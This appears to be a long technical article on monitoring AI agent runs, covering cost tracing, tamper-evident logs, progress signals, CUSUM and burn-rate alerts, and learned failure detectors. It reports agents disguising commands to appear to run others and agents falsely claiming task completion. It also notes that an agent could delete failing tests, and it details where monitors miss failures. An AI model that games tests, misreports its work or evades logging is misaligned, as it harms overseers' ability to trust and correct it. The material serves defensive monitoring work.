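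Records of each run can also show which feature is responsible for high token use. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* found that 52 of 3,808 archived Codex sessions accounted for half of all input tokens. Those sessions had used a "goal mode" that restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the agent kept polling while it waited, rereading a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens each time. They used about 72 times as many input tokens per session as the others, a difference that a monthly average across all sessions would have hidden.

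### Retries inside a client library

When a client library automatically retries a request, the agent's trace shows only one call. If three attempts each time out after ten seconds and the fourth succeeds, the span records "OK, 31 seconds", which could also describe one slow request. Giving each attempt its own span beneath the tool call, with an attempt number and any idempotency key, makes the retries visible. In the earlier example of stacked retries, an investigator could then trace the four entries to all 64 database requests, provided that every layer passes on the trace ID.

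Users often can't add these spans because the retries happen in somebody else's software. In late June 2026, Codex users found their allowances falling while they were idle, and a single message sometimes used up the whole allowance. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the problem to several overlapping faults, including repeated background retries, overly frequent automatic code reviews and errors in counting usage. Traffic from the automatic reviews appeared under other models, and the usage record included requests that never finished, so a user who compared the record with a local trace would have found a mismatch without being able to tell what caused it.

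### Bills that arrive late

Billing data is the most reliable record of what a company will owe, but it arrives too late to stop a fast run. InfoQ reported a 24-hour lag in AWS cost data, so the whole ledger incident could have ended before any charges appeared. At the ledger agent's pace, a 24-hour run would cost about $1.2 million.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* treats AWS's billing-level anomaly service as a backstop for gradual increases that don't show up in operational data. For faster failures, it recommends detectors that monitor token use and tool calls, which it says can find rising costs within minutes instead of days. It also recommends labelling charges by agent to show which one spent the money. An agent may complete thousands of runs a day, though, so finding the run responsible still requires the trace.

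A program can estimate the cost during a run by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by their price and adding any tool fees. The company can later compare the estimate with the bill. A large gap suggests that some calls were not recorded, as in the $453 case, or that a count is wrong.

The token count a provider reports can be wrong. In *Gpt-5.6*, a forum user who analysed 22,922 logged calls argues that OpenAI's output count for GPT-5.6 was about nine times the number of tokens the model had generated, because it counted the same reasoning tokens repeatedly. Earlier models were unaffected. If this one user's analysis is right, a company that switched to GPT-5.6 could have seen its recorded output jump suddenly although its agents behaved as before. A monitor should store the model's name with every count and measure normal use again after a change of model.

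### A record the agent cannot change

Agents have already tampered with records of their own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) then examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared board. It found that agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale.

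An agent can damage a log without trying to deceive anyone. Codex keeps its request log in a file on the user's computer, and an agent that can run commands under that user's account can normally delete the user's files. An agent trying to free disk space might delete the log along with other large files. The loss would matter most after a destructive clean-up, when people need the log to work out what is gone.

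The surrounding program should therefore write the record, not the agent, and send each entry at once to a system that the agent has no permission to change. CNCF's post recommends an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits. A chain of fingerprints can also expose tampering. If *r*ₜ is entry number *t* and *H* is a fingerprint function, the program stores

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

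with each entry. Changing entry 5 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An agent that controlled the whole file could recompute the chain, so the program has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

Protecting the log has to be balanced against keeping the agents running. The same post advises that a tool should never wait for the tracing system, so that an outage there loses some telemetry but doesn't stop the agents. That is reasonable for a search, but before a payment or a deletion, it seems safer for the program to store the log entry and refuse the call if it can't.

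Even a protected log can be wrong if it only copies the command an agent appeared to run. The program should record the command at the point where the computer executes it, and compare that record with one from the receiving system, such as the database's list of writes. An agent that can change its transcript usually cannot edit both records.

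## Telling a stuck run from hard work

Even a complete record can leave it unclear whether an agent is stuck or is working through a hard task. People who watch agents often reason like this:

1. This run is longer, costlier and more repetitive than most.
2. Healthy runs are rarely like that.
3. So this run is probably failing.

A trace can show that the first statement is true. The conclusion also depends on the second, which is reasonable for routine work but often wrong for hard tasks.

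### Healthy runs can be long and full of errors

Failed runs tend to be longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that, for the widely used coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands, failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones and varied more in length.

Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks in 20 steps each and completes 90, then attempts 100 hard tasks in 60 steps each and completes 40. Its failed runs average about 54 steps and its successful runs about 32, even though failed and successful runs took the same number of steps within each kind of task.

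Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this explanation on 9,374 runs, in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 software bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But in comparisons of runs on the same bug, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps to the failed runs' 39.6. They were longer on 263 of the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't.

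That comparison also has a weakness, because it covers different agents, and better agents may take more steps to test their work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and the task the same by running each of eight models four times on every bug, then ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. For a given agent on a given task, an unusually high cost was therefore weak evidence of failure.

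Errors are also common in successful runs. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs in which seven models from 2025 worked at a command line. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so their presence hardly distinguished the two groups.

The agents' reactions differed much more. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while it could still recover, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took twelve. The annotators could see how each run ended, which may have influenced what they counted as a response, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

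### Signs of progress

A progress signal is recorded evidence that a run has moved closer to its goal. The common signals, from most to least reliable, are externally checked milestones, new facts or sources, changed files, and the agent's own report.

A milestone is externally checked if something outside the agent confirms it, for example when a tax authority's service accepts the number on an invoice. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured how much the outside check matters. Their agent edited a sign-up website, and a simulator that the agent couldn't reach counted how many artificial visitors signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

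A stronger model then judged the edits in 18 of those rounds. It could read the complete files and every change but not the sign-up count. It approved nine edits, including four that had lowered sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight that had raised them. On a different task, whose five requirements were visible in the files, the same judge made no mistakes. A model that reads a trace can probably confirm a milestone if the trace contains the proof, but using a better model won't help if the proof is missing.

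Milestones are misleading when they measure the wrong thing. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs that none of the 19 agents fixed, even though each needed only a small change in one file. The best agents found the right file every time, and their fixes passed the agents' own tests but failed the official ones. An agent can also raise the share of passing tests by deleting the failing ones. A monitor should therefore count passes against a fixed list of tests that the agent can't edit.

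Reaching a milestone is stronger evidence of progress than not reaching one is of a stuck run, because milestones can be far apart. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which tracks an agent's beliefs during long tasks, warns against confusing an unfinished requirement with stalled progress. An agent may spend thirty steps on one requirement and get closer to meeting it throughout.

Counting new facts or sources fills some of these gaps, and a program can do it without a judge. But an agent can keep opening new pages that are irrelevant to the question, and the CodeGym agents often failed even when their repeated calls returned something new. The count also misses useful work that adds no facts, such as a long calculation or checking a draft.

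Changes to files are mainly a sign of activity, not progress. When Bai and colleagues compared an agent's runs on the same task, the costlier runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same file. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two runs on one bug in the web framework Django. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps, made one edit to the source code and fixed the bug. GPT-4 took 36 steps, edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. The runs were too similar in length to tell apart by step count, and counting edits as progress would have ranked the failed run higher.

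An agent can keep changing files without a single error after a run has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error appeared at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Checking the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

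A lack of early edits is no cause for alarm either. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents that read more before their first edit fixed more bugs, and the researchers suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent edits too early. But they also found that each agent starts in much the same way whatever the task, so this signal would mostly separate weak agents from strong ones and be of little use for detecting which of one agent's runs is failing.

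The agent's own report is the easiest signal to collect and the least reliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end every message with a label for the stage of the task, then compared the label with the actual state of the system:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
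| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra don't count a formatting fault that would have made every label invalid. Most of the wrong mid-task labels were for a stage the agent had already passed, and GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion were also for earlier stages. A monitor that relied on these labels could classify a run as stuck when it was still progressing or even finished.

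Agents also sometimes claim to have finished a task when they haven't. In a scripted test, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The share of reports that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, usually from the point where they could no longer recover.

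Asking an agent to report its progress as a percentage instead of a stage doesn't seem to help, at least with small models. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) found that ordinary agents' progress estimates differed on average by less than two percentage points between successful and failed runs.

A second model can also score the trace. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 gives each turn a stagnation score from 0 to 1, with high scores for repeating a strategy that has already failed. Such a judge may recognise repetition well, but Park and Choi's results suggest that it will have trouble judging whether a new strategy is working.

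Any judge also needs to be given the goal. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the first part of a run and decide whether the agent was already past recovery. The model caught 18.2% of those runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The gain was largest where the agent had ignored a requirement, with the share caught rising from 3% to 22%.

### A study of 165 runs

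In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined several of these signals. They ran three cooperating agents on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require searching, reading files and calculating. An orchestrator chose each action, a search agent found and summarised sources, and an execution agent ran programs. Each run could use up to eight orchestrator steps and eight tool calls, with a soft limit of 25,000 tokens.

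A program read the trace during each run and issued warnings that didn't stop the run. It checked for repeated or alternating actions, steps that added few new sources or facts, missing evidence, streaks of tool failures, and heavy spending with little new information.

The system produced a usable final answer in 98 runs and none in 67. Comparing those outcomes with the warnings gives this table:

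| | Warned | Not warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| Usable answer | 27 | 71 | 98 |

About two thirds of the warned runs failed, compared with 13% of the others. The 56 warned runs that failed used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning (median 61.1%). Stopping those runs at the first warning could have saved at most that share of their tokens. Stopping every warned run would also have lost 27 usable answers, more than a quarter of the total.

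An answer counted as "usable" if the orchestrator marked it that way, even if it was wrong. The researchers checked 30 of these answers, ten from each of GAIA's three difficulty levels, and found only 12 correct. Some of the 27 warnings may therefore have correctly flagged runs that ended in wrong answers.

Li and colleagues also calculated how strongly each signal correlated with failure, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

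| Signal | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|
| Any warning | 0.55 |
| Share of tool calls that failed | 0.39 |
| Total tokens | 0.27 |
| Number of tool calls | 0.18 |

Total token use accounts for only about 7% of the variation in outcome (the square of its correlation). The advantage of warnings is probably somewhat overstated, because repeated actions both triggered warnings and caused the system to end some runs. The study's eight-step limit also excluded long, healthy runs, the runs a monitor is most likely to mistake for failures.

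One run that recovered involved US standards for the butterfat in ice cream. The execution agent failed three times in a row, which set off a warning, but the run still produced a usable answer, and its sources supported most of the answer's sentences. It used 8,869 tokens, slightly below the average for its difficulty level. In another run, about the indentation of a poem by Audre Lorde, every tool call succeeded, but the agents kept repeating a search and reopening the same pages until the system stopped them. A monitor that watched only tool errors would have flagged the first run as stuck and missed the problem in the second.

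The study also defines a wasted-computation ratio. The cost of a run is

*C* = α*T* + β*H* + γ*R* + δ*X*

where *T* is the number of tokens, *H* the tool calls, *R* the retries and *X* the attempts to execute a program. The Greek letters are the price of each. The ratio divides the cost of all unusable runs by the cost of all runs. If seven usable runs cost $1 each and three unusable ones cost $2 each, it is 6/13, or 46%.

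Li and colleagues didn't calculate the ratio for their own runs, because prices differ between companies and any single set of prices would have been arbitrary. A company that knows its prices can use the ratio to track waste over time, but not to estimate possible savings, because it includes money spent before anyone could have noticed a problem and leaves out waste in runs that eventually succeed.

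The researchers also tried acting on the warnings in a pilot of ten medium-difficulty tasks. A loop warning required the system to vary its search, and a missing-evidence warning required it to open a source before answering. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 in the main study. Even if the changes had no effect, a result at least that good would occur about one time in five.

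The share of tokens used after the first warning was 30.4% in the pilot's failed runs, compared with 63.8% in the main study's failed runs of the same difficulty. But only one of the pilot's failed runs had a warning, so the 30.4% comes from a single run. The pilot showed that a system can act on such warnings automatically, but it was far too small to show that doing so saves money.

### What counts as normal

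A baseline is the range of behaviour measured in healthy runs on comparable tasks. The tasks have to be comparable because token use varies with difficulty. In Li and colleagues' data, runs at GAIA's hardest level used twice as many tokens on average as runs at the easiest (16,389 against 8,152), but failed at similar rates (46% and 42%). A single token threshold for all levels would mostly have flagged hard questions.

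People's estimates of how hard a task is don't reliably predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the bugs that experts expected to fix in under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Measured differences between kinds of work are a better guide. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens to solve a problem in OCaml as to solve it in Python.

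Each model needs its own baseline too. On the same bugs, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5, and a gap remained on the 230 bugs that every model in the study fixed. The baseline also depends on the program surrounding the model. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of finishing the same feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between such programs.

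Medians and high percentiles describe this kind of data better than means, because a few very expensive runs can pull the mean far above the typical run. If 99 runs cost $1 and one costs $101, the mean is $2 and the median is $1. The 95th percentile, the value that 95% of healthy runs stay below, shows how high normal runs go. More extreme percentiles need more data, and a company with a few hundred runs can't estimate the 99.9th because only about one run in a thousand lies above it.

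The longest runs can get longer while the typical run stays the same length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The company attributes this partly to users giving the agent more ambitious tasks. An alarm set at 25 minutes would have gone off increasingly often, even if nothing had gone wrong.

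Switching to a new model can make an agent's token count jump while its spending falls, even if its workload stays the same. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did. An alarm set at 100,000 tokens would therefore go off on text that used to count as about 77,000. But the price of a million input tokens fell from $3 to $2, so sending the same text costs about 13% less.

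After changing models, a company should at least remeasure tokens, cost, steps and tool errors per run, and the share of healthy runs that trigger a warning. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* tells customers to "re-baseline cost" and retest the effort setting, because the same level no longer produces the same amount of thinking. The new model's longer notes between tool calls are also hidden by default, so a monitor that relies on them would have much less text to check.

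Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction. It now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions separately on each model. A smaller company can do something similar by running a fixed set of known tasks before and after each change and comparing the medians and 95th percentiles.

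### Steps, runs and the whole fleet

A monitor can compare single steps, whole runs or entire fleets. For a step, it compares one call with similar calls, as the growth monitor does when a tool returns an unusually long result. For a run, it compares the totals and progress so far with the baseline for that kind of task. For a fleet, meaning all of a company's runs together, it compares this week's runs with last week's.

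Some failures are visible only in data from many runs. Suppose an update makes a service reject the first three requests of every run and accept the fourth. Every task still succeeds, but each run makes three needless retries, and the average cost of a run rises from $0.10 to $0.13. The cost of healthy runs already had a standard deviation of $0.08, so no single run looks unusual. At 10,000 runs a day, the company pays an extra $300 a day and sends the service 30,000 useless requests.

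The change is visible in the fleet average because random differences between runs largely cancel out. The average of *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. For 10,000 runs, the average has a standard deviation of $0.08/100, or $0.0008, so a rise of $0.03 is far too large to be chance. The median number of retries would show the problem more directly, by rising from zero to three.

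On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles sessions that have been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The agent carried on but became forgetful and repetitive. Its requests also no longer matched the cache, which probably explains why users' allowances ran out faster than they expected.

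Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The company writes that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Two other changes had affected different groups of users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague decline. Comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with sessions that hadn't might have exposed the fault sooner than any total across all sessions.

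Fleet comparisons can't identify which run to stop, and one stuck run among 10,000 won't move the median. A shift towards harder tasks can also look like a fault unless the company compares each type of task separately.

The same measurement won't work for every failure. For each of these look-alike pairs, one signal separates the two better than length or cost does:

| Failure | Healthy look-alike | Best signal |
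|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps editing the same file without fixing the bug | An agent fixes a hard bug after many failed tests | Number of required tests passed, from a list the agent can't edit |
| A tool fails repeatedly and the agent resends the same request | A tool fails repeatedly and the agent finds another way | Whether the agent changes its approach after the error |
| A search keeps opening new pages that don't help | A broad question needs many sources | Number of parts of the question with a supporting source |
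| Every run costs more because of needless retries | Every run costs more because a new model is more expensive | Attempts per successful call across the fleet |

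## Raising an alarm from small signs that add up

Even a good signal may change too little at any one step to stand out. Suppose an agent's healthy runs add an average of 1,000 tokens to the context per step, with a standard deviation of 400. One run goes wrong and starts adding 1,600 tokens at every step. A common rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which here means more than 2,200 tokens, so the failing run never triggers the alarm. The growth monitor for poisoned inputs has the same weakness because it checks each increase separately.

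Lowering the threshold causes too many false alarms. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 7% of healthy steps are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A monitor with its threshold there would flag about three quarters of healthy 20-step runs at least once.

### How a cumulative sum works

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. Let *z*ₜ be the number of standard deviations by which step *t* exceeds the healthy mean. The monitor starts with *S*₀ = 0 and updates one number after each step:

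*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The method raises an alarm when *S*ₜ is greater than a threshold *h*. In the example, *z* = (1,600 − 1,000) / 400 = 1.5 at every step. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the sum grows by 1 each step and triggers the alarm at the sixth, when it reaches 6. A rule that only checks whether *z* is above 3 would never raise an alarm here.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the purpose of *k* and of the reset to zero. A plain running total of *z* drifts further from zero the longer a healthy run lasts and would eventually cross any threshold. Subtracting *k* pulls the total down during healthy work. The reset keeps a long healthy stretch from delaying a later alarm. Without it, twenty healthy steps would take the total to about −10, and the failing run would need sixteen steps instead of six to pass 5.

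The best *k* is half the size of the shift the monitor is meant to catch. No other rule with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift faster on average. A *k* of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, and 0.75 would suit the example slightly better. If each version may raise one false alarm per 1,000 healthy steps, a *k* of 0.5 needs a threshold of 5.07 and raises the alarm at step six, while a *k* of 0.75 needs a threshold of 3.54 and raises it at step five.

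If runs last 50 steps, one false alarm per 1,000 steps affects roughly one healthy run in twenty. With *k* = 0.5, lowering *h* to 3.5 makes alarms faster but causes a false one every 200 steps, or in roughly one healthy run in five.

Real steps vary at random, so a single-step rule does eventually catch a small shift by luck. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of steps before each rule raises an alarm, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5:

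| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single value beyond 3 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The single-value rule is faster for large shifts, so it makes sense to run both.

A CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the problem began, which is the step after the sum was last at zero. If the sum was last at zero at step 30 and the alarm came at step 36, an investigator can start reading the trace at step 31.

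These figures apply only if each step varies independently of the one before, which is seldom true of agents. For example, a slow tool can delay several calls in a row. In an example from Bourazas, where half of each deviation carries over to the next value, the average time between false alarms falls from 200 steps to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the earlier ones and add up the prediction errors instead.

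### Burn-rate alerts for spending

A company can watch the total spending of all its runs in a similar way. Engineers who run online services often give each service an error budget, the number of failed requests it may have in a month. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as how fast a service uses up that budget. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

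For agents, the budget can be an allowance for unexpected spending. Suppose a company allows $3,000 a month on top of the normal cost of its healthy runs. A burn rate of 1 is then $3,000 / 720 hours, or about $4.17 an hour. Google's suggested settings become:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate above | Excess spending in the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | $60 (2% of the allowance) | Page an engineer |
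| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | $150 (5%) | Page an engineer |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | $300 (10%) | Open a ticket |

An alert requires a high burn rate in both windows. The long window shows that the total is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that the spending is continuing. If a run wastes $65 in ten minutes and stops, the one-hour total stays above $60 for most of the next hour, but the alert clears within five minutes of the run stopping. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same one-hour and six-hour settings for the company's monitoring product.

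The slower rules catch overspending that the fastest one misses. Excess spending of $20 an hour is a burn rate of 4.8, which is too low to page anyone but would use up the allowance in just over six days. The three-day rule would open a ticket after 15 hours. The ledger agent spent more than $830 a minute, so it would have passed $60 within five seconds, and almost all the delay would come from collecting the cost data.

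The allowance should cover only excess spending because a healthy company spends most of its agent budget, whereas a healthy service makes few errors. If the burn rate counted all spending, it would stay at the three-day threshold throughout a month that went exactly to plan.

Burn rates are also unreliable when there is little traffic. Google gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour and is allowed to fail on 0.1% of them. One failed request is 10% of that hour's traffic, which is 100 times the allowed rate (a burn rate of 100), so an engineer is paged. A small company could similarly be paged for one legitimate $65 job. It would do better to compare that job with similar ones.

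### A monitor trained on healthy runs

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to individual agent runs. The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, and 770 of the runs came from live agents with real tools. The agents used Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are small or old by late 2026, and current agents may fail in different ways.

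The monitor needs no examples of failure. It works like this:

1. After each step, a program turns the telemetry into 43 numbers. They describe the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the action, including the tool, the delay and any error.
2. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step.
3. The monitor measures the prediction error and compares it with the errors in healthy runs.
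4. It keeps a separate CUSUM for text, uncertainty and action, and uses the highest of the three as the run's score. A single average over all 43 numbers would dilute a shift in the four that measure uncertainty.
5. It raises an alarm above a threshold that 5% of a separate set of healthy runs exceed.

Fitting the network takes 1.7 seconds, because its internal connections are random and only its output layer needs fitting. Preparing and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond in total. The separate sums seem to matter more than the choice of network. When Dubey added them to a more conventional network, that network did better than the original, although it took 68 seconds to fit.

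To know the exact onset, Dubey deliberately caused failures during runs. Detection varied widely across nine datasets, not all of which contained every kind of failure:

| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Loop | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

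For tool-error cascades, the rate was at least 55% in seven of the nine datasets. The weak results all involve bad content, which may not change the agent's behaviour. When Dubey added nine measures of the content, such as whether a result fits the query, one version of the monitor caught 58% of content failures, up from 27%.

Adding up evidence across steps helped more when a failure had longer to develop. Compared with a memoryless monitor, which scores how unusual each step is on its own, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 0.09 higher when a failure had at most three steps to develop after onset, 0.14 higher with four to eight steps, and 0.40 higher with nine or more. Out of 1,002 injected failures, both monitors caught 372, only the CUSUM monitor caught 273, only the memoryless one caught 57, and neither caught 300. On datasets of short runs, the memoryless monitor was better at ranking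 failed runs above healthy ones.

### Where that monitor failed

The monitor barely beat chance on a new model until Dubey refitted it. After fitting it to healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B, Dubey tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Refitting is quick, but a company first has to collect runs from the new model and confirm that they are healthy. Until then, it has no working monitor during the period when an unfamiliar model is most likely to behave unexpectedly.

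The threshold also failed on an outside dataset, AFTraj-2K. Across 1,882 runs, the monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.745) but caught only 4.8% of failures at its 5% false-alarm setting. Flagging one run in twenty at random would have caught about as many. Most of these failures were short: 61% ended within three steps of onset, and only 7% lasted nine or more. Among those longer failures, the monitor caught 51% and the memoryless one caught 17%. The dataset is therefore a poor test of slow-motion failures, but a company whose agents fail quickly could expect similarly weak results.

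Natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. In 30 runs with a more random sampling setting, eleven failed without any interference. Seven stopped silently, three invented a count, and one gave an answer that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts and ranked the failed runs no better than chance. Even after Dubey fitted it to healthy runs with the same sampling setting, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the results for injected failures may not carry over to natural ones.

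Every monitor that relied on surprise at each step also missed slow drift away from the goal. The network predicts each step from the previous ones, so if an agent changes direction gradually, the predictions change too. A CUSUM can add up small signs only if they are larger than *k*, so if each step is only 0.3 standard deviations more surprising than normal and *k* is 0.5, the sum tends to fall back to zero. A smaller *k* would help in theory, but it would also need a higher threshold and more steps. Comparing the current step with the original goal seems more promising, although the study's version of this detected slow drift only weakly.

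A plausible wrong value leaves no sign in the telemetry. If a tool returns a price of $1,250 instead of $1,520, the result has the right format and the agent behaves normally, so only a comparison with another source can reveal the error. On ATBench, a different outside dataset, the monitor caught 51% of runs in which an agent used more privileges than it needed but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

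### Rules and AI judges on the same work

Simple rules did better than the monitor when the task had a result that a program could check. One of Dubey's rules recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, the results were:

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
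|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the rules after looking at failures in these runs, which gave the rules an unfair advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged rules caught 54% of failures without the coverage check and 93% with it, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Unlike the monitor, they also worked on Llama 3.1 8B without refitting, catching all 110 failures and flagging none of ten healthy runs.

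These rules work only if somebody knows in advance which calls a task requires and how to calculate its result, which is easy for an invoice and hard for open-ended research. They also catch errors late, because a program can't check a total until the agent has stated it. They can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer, but by then the agent has already spent the money and made its changes.

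Another rule checks during the run whether each tool result has a format that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of failures with corrupted content and 44% of loops, but none of the other injected failures. Of its 218 correct alarms, 215 came within one step of the start of the failure. For a company that knows its tools' formats, this is probably the best rule to add first.

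Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. It detected all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. The CUSUM monitor caught every case of corrupted content in the same dataset, so the two complement each other.

An earlier simulation in the study had assumed a much better judge, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms. The monitor called the judge only when a run looked suspicious. It made about 8% of the calls needed to judge every step and recovered 82% of the detections. With the measured rates, the monitor still saved calls, but it recovered 43% of the detections.

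### Monitors that learn from past runs

Other monitors differ mainly in the labels they need. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network on 5,752 normal runs to recognise whether a sequence of steps fits its task and has a normal order. Training used no failed runs, but Advani chose the alarm threshold using artificial failures, which GPT-5 made by inserting wrong steps into good runs. In one example, the agent closes a music app halfway through a request for song charts.

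Trajectory Guard caught 91% of similar artificial failures, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 5% of healthy runs. It also caught 86% and 92% of failures in two outside collections, but neither contained healthy runs, so those tests couldn't measure false alarms. A check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

The method is a doubtful choice for slow failures because it does worse on longer runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. The network compresses the whole sequence into a vector of fixed size, and long healthy runs can look abnormal because they don't fit well.

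*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on whether each past run succeeded, a label many companies already have. The network reads a run step by step and estimates the probability that it will fail within a chosen number of further steps, or at any later point. A language model helps once, before training, to work out how to read each trace format, but it isn't needed to score each step.

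The researchers trained and tested the detector on about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The actual false-alarm rate ranged from about 7% to 13%.

Predicting further ahead gives earlier warnings but can catch fewer failures. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the version that predicted three steps ahead caught 96% of failed runs, with an average of 22% of the run left. The version that predicted eventual failure caught 88%, with an average of 62% left. These averages count a missed failure as no warning. An older statistical method caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left, too late for an alarm to save much.

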